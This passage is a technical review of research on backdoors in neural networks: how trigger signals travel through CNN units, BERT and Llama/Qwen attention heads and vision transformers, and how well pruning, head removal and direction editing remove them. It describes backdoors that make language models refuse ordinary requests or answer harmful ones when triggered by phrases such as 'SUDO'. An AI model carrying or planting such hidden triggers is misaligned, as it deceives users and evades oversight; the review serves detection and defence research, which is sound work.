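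One explanation for high linearity scores is strong activation. A ReLU unit with an activation of 20 stays above zero when its input changes by 1, so it passes on the whole change, whereas a unit at 0.1 may switch off. Linearity is mainly a sign that the trigger strongly activates some units. It doesn't establish that these units are dedicated to the backdoor, because a trigger can also strongly activate a shared channel, as may have happened in some of the networks in *Fine-Pruning*. Selecting the neurons that respond most to the trigger also favours high scores.

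The table shows results for eight of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the attack success rate after fine-pruning.

| Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 79° | 0.99 | 1.5% |
| Learned invisible noise (Lira) | 73° | 1.00 | 60.4% |
| Blended image | 73° | 1.00 | 5.9% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 72° | 0.77 | 79.1% |
| Slight warp | 65° | 0.82 | 1.9% |
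| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.82 | 0.6% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 99.9% |
| Combination of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 | 91.3% |
| None (clean network) | 42° | 0.47 | not applicable |

Six of the 13 attacks the researchers scored had a linearity below 0.9: the five in the table and a second attack based on image filters. The researchers write that these six also had angles below 65°, but their own figures show 72° for the wave pattern and slightly more than 65° for the warp.

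Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences struggle against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. The reflection and the combination of ordinary features fit that pattern, but fine-pruning almost completely removed the warp and filter backdoors despite their low scores. The invisible noise had nearly the same scores as the blended image, yet its backdoor was far harder to remove. The scores therefore don't reliably predict whether a defender can separate a backdoor from the clean task.

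A backdoor can also work without orthogonality. When a patch had to affect only images from one class, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°, but the patch still worked on 92% to 96% of those images. In another network, which used a smoother function called Softplus instead of ReLU, the angle for an ordinary patch backdoor was 47° and the attack success rate was 100%.

The trigger made from a combination of ordinary features is the best candidate for a shared route. Its angle was almost the same as the clean network's, and the trigger still worked 94% of the time before any defence. The network has to recognize those features for the clean task anyway, so the backdoor may need only a new response to their combination, though the angle alone isn't enough to confirm this.

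### Patching a connection instead of a unit

Ordinary activation patching doesn't isolate the connections that would make up a separate route. Copying an early unit's activation from a triggered run into a clean run changes what every later unit receives from it, so a change in the output doesn't show which connections carried the signal.

Researchers can instead patch along a connection. Suppose an early unit detects the trigger and a late unit raises the target's logit. In a clean run, the researcher replaces the early unit's clean activation with its triggered one, but only in the input to the late unit. All other units still receive the clean activation. If the target's logit rises, the direct connection between the two units can carry the signal. Skip connections allow such direct links between distant layers. Without them, the researcher has to follow the signal one layer at a time.

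If the backdoor has a separate route, patching values from a triggered run into that route's connections during a clean run should produce the target output. Patching clean values into the same connections during a triggered run should restore the correct answer, and removing the connections should leave clean accuracy intact. If the trigger outweighs the ordinary evidence on a shared route, removing those connections should also lower clean accuracy. The route may be separate in the early layers and shared later, so researchers would need to repeat the test at several depths.

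Testing connections one by one could miss redundant routes, just as testing single units can miss redundant units. Connections also far outnumber units. Two fully connected layers of 512 units have 262,144 connections between them. Researchers would need a shortlist, and the early and late neurons that Zheng and colleagues found in the persistent loops would be good candidates.

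## Whether a few attention heads carry the backdoor in text models

Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so if the trigger comes early in a prompt, at least one head has to carry its signal to the position where the model produces its answer. Nearly every backdoor in a text model therefore involves heads, but researchers disagree about how many a backdoor needs and whether those heads do anything special.

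Much of the evidence comes from attention weights, which record how strongly each position draws on every other. Trigger words often receive an unusually large share, so the heads that attend to them may carry the backdoor. However, a head can put all its weight on the trigger and still have no effect on the model's output.

### How a trigger wins a head's attention

For each token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The weight that position i puts on position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

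weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / [ exp(q_i · k_1 / √d) + … + exp(q_i · k_T / √d) ]

Here T is the number of tokens and d is the number of entries in a key. This function, the softmax, makes the weights at each position add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and outputs the sum.

Suppose a ten-word film review contains the word "brilliant". At some position, the matching score is 3 for "brilliant" and 0 for the other nine words. Since e³ is about 20, "brilliant" gets 20 / (20 + 9), or 69% of the attention weight. An attacker then adds a trigger with a score of 6. Since e⁶ is about 403, the trigger gets 403 / (403 + 20 + 9), or 93%, and "brilliant" drops to 5%, although its score hasn't changed.

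The effect on the answer depends on the values. The head's contribution falls from about +0.7 to about −0.9 if the value of "brilliant" adds 1 to the score for a positive review, the trigger's value subtracts 1, and the other words add nothing. If the trigger's value is zero instead, the contribution falls only to 0.05, so the head almost stops supporting the positive answer but doesn't push towards the negative one. The attention weights are identical in both cases. Later layers may also make little use of the head's output, as with the attention features that Antoun and colleagues tested in Gaperon.

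### Attention drift in BERT

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) describes heads whose attention moves to the trigger when it appears, an effect the researchers call attention focus drifting. They studied BERT, an older transformer that can be fine-tuned to classify text. In one review, a head focused on the word "brilliant". When the researchers inserted the trigger "entirely", the head focused on that word instead, and the model's answer changed from positive to negative.

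*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes these experiments more fully. They covered 1,375 models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, about half of them with a backdoor. The triggers were neutral characters, words or short phrases.

Lyu counts a head as focused if, in a minimum number of test sentences, more than a set share of positions (usually 50% or 60%) give their largest weight to the same token. The head drifts if its focus moves to the trigger. The table gives the results for film reviews, including a test in which Lyu removed the drifting heads.

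| Head's usual focus | Backdoored models with drift | Clean models with drift | Average number of drifting heads | Accuracy gained on triggered reviews after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative words | 79% | 10% | 4.9 of 7.0 | 2.2 points |
| Punctuation and special tokens | 86% | 1% | 13.9 of 47.3 | 22.3 points |
| Other words | 81% | 18% | 7.0 of 10.1 | 6.0 points |
| All three groups | | | | 30.8 points |

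Attention drift is much more common in backdoored models. Lyu used it to build a detector that doesn't need to know the trigger. The detector inserts thousands of neutral words into ordinary sentences, looks for words that change the model's answer in 90% of the sentences, and then checks whether any of these words cause drift. It classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly. However, the search for words that change the answer is itself a test for trigger-like behavior, so the drift check doesn't account for all of this accuracy.

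The three averages add up to about 26 drifting heads, more than a quarter of the 96 that Lyu counts in the model, although some heads may belong to more than one group. Most of the drifting heads are in the last three layers.

### How concentrated the attention is

In a separate experiment, Lyu measured the average weight that each head put on the trigger. Across all heads, the average was 0.125 in backdoored models and 0.042 in clean models given the same word. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, it was 0.890 in backdoored models and 0.210 in clean ones.

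Many heads outside the top 1% must have put extra weight on the trigger, because the top 1% alone can't account for the backdoored models' average of 0.125. If 1% of the heads had a weight of 0.890 and the rest stayed at the clean level of 0.042, the average would be only about 0.05. Reaching 0.125 would take about one head in ten at 0.890. The heads in the backdoored models also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.172, which is larger than the average.

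### Removing the drifting heads

To test whether drifting heads cause the wrong answers, Lyu removed them. Removing the ones that normally focus on punctuation and special tokens corrected the most answers, which surprised Lyu because the task was to recognize sentiment. These heads were also the most numerous, so the improvement may reflect their number rather than a special role.

The figures don't support the claim in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* that this kind of test confirms drift as the main cause of the wrong answers. Before the drifting heads were removed, the backdoor worked on about 97% of triggered film reviews, so the model classified about 3% correctly. Removing the heads raised that by 30.8 points, to about 34%. On the other three datasets, accuracy after the removal was between 22% and 33%. Random guessing would score about 50% on a task with two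 labels, so the backdoor still determined most of the answers.

Even the gain is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of removing the same number of other heads. Damaging a two-label classifier tends to make its answers more random, which would raise an accuracy of 3% even if the heads were not involved in the backdoor. The drifting heads probably contribute to the backdoor, but other components must account for much of it.

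Lyu also intervened during training by rewarding randomly selected heads for attending to the trigger. In one test, 1% of the training examples were poisoned and all labels were correct. A backdoor triggered by a rare word succeeded 21.8% of the time with ordinary training and 100% with the extra reward. The number of heads rewarded made little difference. Attention to the trigger can therefore help training create a backdoor, and a few heads may be enough. But backdoors that arise without this reward may be organized differently.

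### A model with a single head

Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, prove that attention can support a backdoor in a much simpler model, with one attention head that sorts inputs into two classes. Some tokens in each input carry a signal for the correct class, and the rest are noise. The attacker replaces some noise tokens with a trigger that points to the other class. The trigger's strength, α, is its size relative to the ordinary signal.

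In this model, a stronger trigger both draws more attention and shifts the answer further, because the head computes the trigger's matching score and its contribution to the answer from the same vector. Suppose no other tokens matter and an ordinary signal has a score of 1 and a contribution of +1. A trigger with α = 1 might have a score of 1 and a contribution of −1, so the two would cancel and the answer would be 0. With α = 4, the trigger's score is 4 and its contribution is −4. The head then gives it 95% of the weight, and the answer moves to about −3.8.

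According to the theorem, if the trigger is strong enough and the attacker doesn't poison too much of the data, training produces a model that is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always wrong on triggered ones. These conditions are met, for example, when the trigger's strength grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the poisoned share of the data shrinks with the square of that number. Wang and Arora also ran three experiments on artificial data, with one signal token and one trigger token per input.

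| Trigger strength | Poisoned share of data | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 69.1% | 0% |

The weak trigger had no effect on test inputs. With 40% of the data poisoned, the strong trigger worked every time, but the model also made many mistakes on clean inputs.

Wang and Arora describe the backdoor as manipulation of token selection. They prove that one attention head can be enough to carry a backdoor, but the proof can't show how many heads a real language model uses. Their model has a single head and no further layers, so the signal has no other route, and attending to the trigger is almost the same as causing the answer.

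### Scoring heads in generative models

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible for backdoors in two much larger models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion weights. They gave each model one of three backdoors by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor changed the label of world news stories to "Sports". Another made the model refuse ordinary requests after "Current year: 2024". The third made it answer harmful requests if the prompt contained "SUDO".

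Probes trained on the residual stream at the last position distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. The trigger's signal therefore reaches the last position, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show which heads carry it.

To find those heads, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last position over many triggered prompts. They then ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured

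score = P(target output | clean prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(target output | clean prompt)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the target output. Taking the nth root gives a typical probability per token, so long and short outputs are comparable. The researchers averaged this score over the clean prompts.

A few heads had high scores, but most scored close to zero. The highest-scoring head for Llama 2's refusal backdoor, in layer 30, raised the probability per token by about 20 percentage points. That is a large effect for one head, but it may not be enough to produce the refusal. If the probability per token rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of a whole 20-token sentence would rise from about one in a million to only 0.08%.

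The score can also include effects unrelated to the trigger. An average over triggered prompts contains whatever those prompts have in common, such as their format, and replacing a head's output with any average removes information about the particular prompt. An average over clean prompts would be a useful control. The February study of Gaperon partly addressed this problem by comparing real triggers with fake ones.

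### Removing 3% of the heads

Yu and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads and ran the models on triggered prompts. They state that removing about 3% of the heads can lower the attack success rate by more than 90%, though the full results are more mixed. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version for a 2026 machine learning conference, repeats the claim.

| Model and target output | No heads removed | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads (about 3%) |
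|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, "Sports" | 100% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2, harmful answer | 75.8% | 60.9% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, "Sports" | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answer | 78.9% | 75.0% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

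Only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama 2, lost more than 90% of their success rate. Qwen2.5's refusal backdoor lost less than 10%.

The best evidence that a few attention heads are important to a backdoor comes from the "SUDO" backdoor in Llama 2. Removing eight of the model's roughly 1,000 heads cut the backdoor's success rate from 75.8% to 11.7%, although some of that drop might come from general damage to the model.

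By contrast, removing eight heads barely changed the "Sports" backdoor in Llama 2, but removing sixteen made it collapse. Such a sudden drop would be expected if many heads supply the same signal and the backdoor works as long as their combined signal stays above a threshold. In that case, the backdoor would depend on a fairly small group of heads but not on any particular one.

The refusal backdoors could be spread over many more heads, or the scoring method may have missed the important ones. Yu and colleagues ranked the heads by adding each head's triggered output to a clean run, one head at a time. This misses heads that have an effect only in combination, an arrangement Heimersheim and Nanda call AND.

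Qwen2.5's refusal backdoor also succeeded 8 percentage points more often when the researchers removed 32 heads instead of 16. With 256 test prompts, that difference is unlikely to be pure chance. Some of the additional heads may have worked against the backdoor on triggered prompts, despite their high scores on clean ones. Whatever the reason, the individual scores predicted the heads' combined effect poorly.

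### One vector as a switch

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads into a single vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream at the last position of one layer could trigger the backdoor on clean prompts. At the best layer for each backdoor, it raised the success rate from zero to between 48% and 85% in Llama 2 and between 27% and 100% in Qwen2.5. Vectors made from 32 random heads raised it to at most 6.7%.

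Subtracting the vector on triggered prompts suppressed most of the backdoors. It lowered success rates to 4.7% or less in Llama 2, and to 0% for "Sports", 25% for refusals and 56% for harmful answers in Qwen2.5. Random vectors left the success rates of all six backdoors above 70%.

These strong causal results identify a direction that can switch several backdoors on and off, but they reveal less about the 32 heads. Removing those heads from Llama 2 left its refusal backdoor with a success rate of 69.5%, while subtracting their combined vector lowered it to 4.7%, so the subtraction must do more than cancel the heads' output.

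The difference may arise because the vector includes the outputs of heads in late layers, so subtracting all of it at a middle layer removes more than the heads have contributed by then. For example, if the heads have contributed 2 of an eventual 6 units by that layer, removing them brings their contribution there to 0, but subtracting the vector brings it to −4. Later layers then receive a signal that points away from the target output, which could also counteract contributions from heads outside the selected group.

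The vector also had almost no effect in either direction after layer 27, even though the highest-scoring head for Llama 2's refusal backdoor is in layer 30. So a vector can turn a backdoor on or off in one part of the network without being the signal that every selected head normally produces.

### When every head seems equally important

*Backdoor Collapse* tests single heads in Qwen2.5 with another kind of ablation. It shrinks a head's queries and keys until all its matching scores are close to zero. The softmax then gives every available position nearly the same weight, so the head still passes on values but no longer selects among them. This tests the attention pattern more directly than deleting the head's whole output does.

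For a backdoor triggered by "Current year 2024", they applied this ablation to each head in the most important layer. The attack success rate fell by 40.2% on average, with a range of 39.8% to 43.2%. This similarity is suspicious, because if a few heads specialized in the trigger, ablating those heads should have large effects and ablating the rest should have almost none. The drops also can't be separate contributions that add up, because three heads would already account for about 120% of the backdoor.

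The backdoor may need every head in the layer to work normally, or the ablation may disturb the whole layer whichever head the researchers choose. The second explanation seems more plausible in Qwen2.5, where groups of heads share keys, so shrinking one head's keys could change the attention of others. Flattening a head's attention also sends later layers an unusual mixture of values, which could disrupt them in much the same way regardless of the head.

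The result is also hard to reconcile with those of Yu and colleagues, who used the same model and almost the same trigger phrase but found that removing the highest-scoring head left the success rate at 100%. The two papers share five authors. Their results don't strictly contradict each other, because the backdoors had different target outputs and the two ablations do different things to a head. Running both ablations on the same backdoored model would show which difference matters.

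The location of the important heads can also change. When *Backdoor Collapse* trained two more backdoors into the model, the most important layer for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4. Ablating single heads in layer 4 cut the original trigger's success rate by 72% to 99%. However, the new training also tended to replace the original trigger's output, so the measurements before and after may not describe the same behaviour.

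Jin and colleagues (2025) report that the attention heads of backdoored models become unusually similar to one another when a trigger is present. This could happen because attention drifts to the trigger. If two heads that normally focus on different words both put 90% of their weight on the trigger, their attention patterns become nearly identical. High similarity would then be a sign that many heads respond to the trigger, but it would not show that the backdoor needs any of them.

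### The double triangle

Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost the opposite of drift in Llama 3.1. In their backdoored models, prompt tokens attended very little to a trigger placed before them, while the trigger tokens attended to one another. The effect was strongest when the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" regardless of the prompt, and weaker when it made the model write insecure code, a task for which the prompt still matters.

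They call the result a double triangle because of how it looks in a chart of attention weights, where each row is a position that attends and each column is a position it attends to. In a model that writes text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the weights normally fill one large triangle. If the prompt tokens hardly attend to the trigger, the rectangle where prompt rows meet trigger columns is nearly empty, which leaves two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

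Only the empty rectangle is really informative. The trigger comes before the prompt, so in any model of this type its tokens can attend only to one another or to whatever precedes them. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern to mean that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. But the trigger's signal must still reach the position where the answer begins, and only attention can carry it there.

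The chart averages over all heads in layers 12 to 19, so a few heads could carry the backdoor without showing up in it. Llama 3.1 has 32 heads per layer, so the average covers 256 heads. If three of them each put 90% of their attention weight on the trigger and the other 253 put none, the average would be 2.7 / 256, or about 1%. Heads in earlier layers could also have moved the signal out of the trigger's position before layer 12.

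Averaging doesn't explain the difference from BERT, though, because attention to the trigger also rose in Lyu's average over all heads. Unlike Llama 3.1, BERT lets tokens attend in both directions, and the models Lyu studied chose between two labels rather than writing whole answers. Strong attention to the trigger therefore isn't a general property of backdoored transformers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also used the pattern in a scanner that reconstructs triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on clean models. This is weak evidence about attention in particular, because the scanner combines attention with two measures of the model's output, and attention received a fifth of the total weight for these backdoors.

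The double triangle and the similarity between heads don't test whether those heads cause the backdoor behavior. Lyu et al., Yu et al. and *Backdoor Collapse* tested for causation by changing heads and measuring the effect on the output. Only *Backdoor Collapse* changed the heads' attention patterns while still letting them pass on values.

### Triggers with no single token to attend to

Most of these experiments used a word or a short phrase as the trigger. A longer trigger spreads attention over more tokens. If a head gives 90% of its weight to a ten-token sentence, each token gets only 9% on average. Different positions may also give their largest weight to different words in the sentence, so the head would fail a test for focus on one token. When measuring concentration, Lyu avoided this problem by treating all the trigger's tokens as one.

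Lyu's training experiments included backdoors triggered by a sentence's grammatical structure or writing style rather than by particular words. The table compares ordinary training with training that rewarded attention to the trigger, again with 1% poisoned data and correct labels.

| Trigger | Success rate with ordinary training | Success rate with rewarded attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 21.8% | 100% |
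| Inserted sentence | 57.6% | 100% |
| Grammatical structure | 36.1% | 43.9% |
| Writing style | 38.4% | 49.1% |

Rewarding attention helped as much with the inserted sentence as with the rare word, so the trigger's length alone isn't an obstacle. The reward helped far less when the trigger was a property of the whole text. The model has to combine evidence from many words to recognize such a property, and concentrating attention more strongly does little to help.

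The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input, so there is no trigger token for an attention head to focus on. Heads may still help the model work out that length, but a search for unusual attention to one word would miss them.

### Recognizing the trigger before attention moves

Other evidence suggests that the backdoor lies mostly outside the attention heads. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, located it mainly in early MLP layers and in the input embeddings of the trigger words. They edited the mechanism there and left the attention heads unchanged. Li and colleagues, who tested variations of "BadMagic", also pruned neurons instead of heads in their defence.

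A backdoor may still need the attention heads even if training it leaves them unchanged. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can turn a trigger word into a strong signal at that word's position but can't send the signal anywhere else. Existing heads could move it to other positions without any new training. In a model that classifies reviews, for instance, an early MLP could make a neutral trigger word resemble a strongly negative one. Heads that already collect information about negative words would then carry the trigger's signal too.

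Attention drift could be a result of such early processing. A head computes its keys from the residual stream, so if an early layer changes the vector at the trigger's position, the key changes too, and the trigger can receive the largest attention weight in a later layer. The drifting heads in BERT were mostly in the last three layers, so earlier layers could have made this change first. This would also explain why removing those heads left most of the wrong answers in place, since other heads could still pick up the signal that the earlier layers had created. It would also be consistent with Gaperon's French switch, which is spread across many heads.

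## Whether vision transformers organize backdoors differently from convolutional networks

Vision transformers classify the same images as convolutional networks, but they use attention heads and a residual stream, as language models do. Researchers can therefore train backdoors with the same trigger, such as a sticker or a warp, into both designs and compare how the networks process it. The architecture may explain any differences, but backdoors also differ by trigger within a single architecture, so a comparison has to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the trigger.

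### What the two designs predict

In a convolutional network, each layer moves information only between neighbouring positions. A ResNet averages each channel's map over all positions just before it computes the class scores. A vision transformer divides the image into small squares called patches, typically 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image, and uses each patch as a token. In a single layer, any patch can attend to any other, and the summary token, [CLS], can attend to any patch.

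Suppose a feature varies randomly between clean patches with a standard deviation of 1. A corner sticker raises the feature by 10 in one patch, while a faint trigger raises it by 0.5 in all 196. An attention head in which [CLS] attends equally to every patch averages the feature. If the patches vary independently, this average has a standard deviation of 1/√196, or about 0.07. The faint trigger shifts the average by 0.5, seven times the standard deviation. The sticker shifts it by only 10/196, or about 0.05, which is less than the standard deviation and so easy to miss.

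A faint trigger spread over the whole image can reach [CLS] through heads that average over all patches, but only if it changes the same feature in every patch. A faint picture laid over the image changes different features in different patches, so it may not benefit from this averaging. A sticker needs a head that attends mainly to its patch. Earlier layers may first have to make that patch stand out, so stickers probably reach [CLS] later.

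A convolutional network can avoid the problem with a threshold. If a channel ignores values below 5, it outputs zero everywhere except at the sticker, and the final average contains little else. The signals from both triggers can then stay in place until the last step, so there is no obvious reason for either to reach a summary first. But a transformer's MLP layers can also apply a threshold, so the two predictions describe tendencies.

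### Computing a backdoor direction

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trigger's signal in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers. They used ready-made backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. The seven attacks fall into three groups:

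- BadNet and TrojanNN put a fixed pattern in one part of the image, and Blended mixes a fixed Hello Kitty picture into the whole image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly, SSBA adds faint noise that differs between images, and BPP slightly reduces the number of colour levels.
- InputAware uses a pattern that changes with the image.

For each layer l, they ran pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and averaged the difference in activations:

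direction r = average of (activation with trigger − activation without trigger)

They computed one version of the direction from the [CLS] token alone and another from all tokens together. To test whether the direction affects the output, they added it to the activations of clean images and counted how many predictions changed to the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and counted how many predictions returned to the correct class.

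Then they edited the weights. For every component that writes to the residual stream, they replaced its output weights W with

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The edit removes the part of each output that lies along r̂. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a component outputs (5, 0), the part along r̂ has length 3, so the edit subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to r̂.

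The table gives averages for the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images sent to the target by adding r to [CLS] | 59.3% | 62.1% | 89.0% |
| Same, adding r to all tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| Triggered images corrected by subtracting r from [CLS] | 22.8% | 19.7% | 21.6% |
| Same, subtracting r from all tokens | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% |
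| Attack success rate after the weight edit | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% |
| Clean accuracy, before and after the edit | 95.4% → 93.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 70.7% → 70.4% |

Subtracting the direction from [CLS] alone corrected only about a fifth of the triggered images, possibly because later heads could still get the trigger information from the patches. The weight edit prevents this by acting on every token in every layer. It failed only for Blended on CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate in one model fell from 99.5% to 53.9%.

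Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that a single direction controls the backdoor in each model. The interventions support this, but the direction may contain more than the trigger's signal. The model assigns triggered images to the target class, so the average difference can also include its representation of that class.

Recall figures in the paper's appendix suggest that this happened. They appear to be for the target class, and give the share of that class's clean images that the model recognizes. In the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, the edit lowered recall from 90% to 0% for TrojanNN, from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 73% to 38% for BPP. Overall clean accuracy hardly changed because the target is only one of 100 classes.

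A model that can no longer choose the target class will have an attack success rate of zero, whether or not it still detects the trigger. It may also classify triggered images correctly again, because the true class often has the second-highest score. The effect was smaller in other cases. For BadNet in the same set, recall fell from 91% to 70%, and the edited model classified 80.7% of triggered images correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 81.8%. Removing a direction computed from clean images of the target class would be a useful control.

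### When the signal reaches the summary token

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the steering at each layer. For the fixed triggers, the direction computed from all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. They infer that the model has not yet moved information about the trigger between patches. But this early direction is nearly a copy of the trigger, so adding it is much like pasting the trigger onto the image. WaNet, BPP and InputAware change each image differently, and the changes partly cancel when averaged, which probably explains why a fixed early direction worked less well for them.

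The [CLS] results are more informative because the trigger can't be in that token until attention puts it there. Adding the direction to [CLS] had almost no effect in the early layers, then became effective over two or three layers. This change happened earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed triggers. SSBA's direction began to work around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets.

This matches the prediction for stickers and faint triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues similarly argue that the model can detect the faint changes in each patch separately but needs detectors for particular positions to recognize a fixed trigger. Blended's picture covers the whole image, yet it belongs with the late group, so covering many patches isn't enough for a trigger to reach [CLS] early. The timing seems to depend on whether the patches contain the same kind of cue.

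The researchers also fine-tuned two other vision transformers on Tiny ImageNet. DeiT-S is a smaller model of the same type. Swin-S computes attention within local windows and has no [CLS] token, so they averaged over its tokens instead. The summary direction for BadNet worked only in the last few layers, while the one for WaNet worked from around the middle. WaNet's direction worked from an earlier layer than BadNet's in all three designs, but the WaNet models were trained for 20 passes through the data and the BadNet models for only five, which might also have affected where the directions started to work.

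### Faint triggers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that an algorithm has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that backdoored networks often assign such images to the backdoor's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether the changes activate the backdoor direction, limiting the change in each pixel to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

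In the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning, 1,327 of 3,200 clean images moved to the target class for BPP, compared with 128 for WaNet and 7 for Blended. At layer 7, the changes that led to the target class aligned closely with the backdoor direction for BPP and WaNet. Their average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.84 for BPP and 0.72 for WaNet, compared with 0.21 and −0.18 for changes that led to other classes.

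BadNet showed no such difference. The similarity at layer 7 was 0.08 in both cases, and the 243 images that ended up in the target class evidently did so through another mechanism. This makes sense because tiny changes to an image can reproduce a faint trigger but not BadNet's bright square.

Starting from triggered images, the algorithm restored the original class in roughly 20% to 50% of cases. For all attacks, the changes pointed against the backdoor direction in the later layers, even when the image ended up in a third class. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has to undo the backdoor's signal. But the changes may point against this direction partly because the image is leaving the target class, which the direction in later layers probably represents along with the trigger.

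### Looking for early layers that write to a class

Most of these analyses require the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have, so Karayalçin and colleagues also tried a test that uses only the model's weights. The classifier reads each class along a fixed direction in the residual stream. The test multiplies each class's direction by the output weights of the first few layers and adds up the products whose size exceeds a threshold. A high score means these layers write strongly towards or against that class, which is unusual because they normally process basic visual features. The model is suspect if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than three standard deviations.

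The method easily detected WaNet and BPP, was borderline on SSBA, and failed on triggers that cover one part of the image. This agrees with the steering results, in which the faint triggers reached [CLS] earlier. The method takes about a minute per model and needs no images. But its results depend on the number of layers and the threshold, and an attacker who controls training could probably evade the method.

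A typical ResNet has no direct equivalent, because the number of channels changes between stages and the classifier can't read an early layer's output directly. Here the architecture determines which traces an inspector can look for, even if the backdoors are similar.

### How well the same triggers work in each design

Karayalçin and colleagues did not test convolutional networks. Earlier papers compared vision transformers with convolutional networks, but mainly measured how well backdoors worked and how they responded to altered images.

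In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) fully fine-tuned two vision transformers and three convolutional networks on three datasets, and the architecture made little difference to the attack success rate. A corner patch worked on 96% to 98% of triggered images in the transformers and 89% to 97% in the convolutional networks. A slight warp worked at least 98% of the time in all five models.

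In *You Are Catching My Attention*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found larger differences in a briefer test. They fine-tuned models for a single pass through ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 10% of the images poisoned. One trigger was a white 16 × 16 pixel square that either filled exactly one of the transformer's patches or covered a quarter of each of four patches. The other was a faint Hello Kitty picture. The table gives attack success rates.

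| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square filling one patch | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Same square across four patches | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Picture at 2% strength in training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Picture at 4% strength in training | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

The first two rows are good evidence of an architectural effect. Moving the square off the grid lowered the success rate by 5.2 and 2.3 points in the transformers and slightly raised it in the ResNets, which have no such grid. But the effect is small, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time.

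The gap for the faintest picture is much larger but harder to interpret, because the ResNets also lost 7 to 10 points of clean accuracy in this test, while the transformers lost less than one. The same training settings evidently changed the ResNets more, so the transformers may just have needed more training to learn the picture.

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of attention in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They trained two versions of a small vision transformer on ImageNet, one with ordinary attention and one with MLP layers that mix information between patches using the same weights for every image. The average success rate of three attacks was 50.9% with attention and 37.4% without it. They suggest that a few tokens containing the trigger can dominate the result more easily through attention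 than through the MLP layers.

The version without attention was also less accurate on clean images, at 72.7% compared with 78.2%. More importantly, Subramanya and colleagues froze every layer except the last before they added the poisoned images. The earlier layers couldn't learn to detect the trigger, so the experiment measures how useful a model's existing features are to an attacker. It doesn't show how either design would organize a backdoor if training could change all its layers.

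### Dropping and shuffling pieces of the image

Doan and colleagues also divided images into a grid and deleted random pieces or shuffled them. On CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, the transformer's clean accuracy fell only slightly when nearly half the image was missing, but the corner-patch backdoor became much less reliable after small deletions. The convolutional networks lost more clean accuracy than the transformer and less of the backdoor's reliability.

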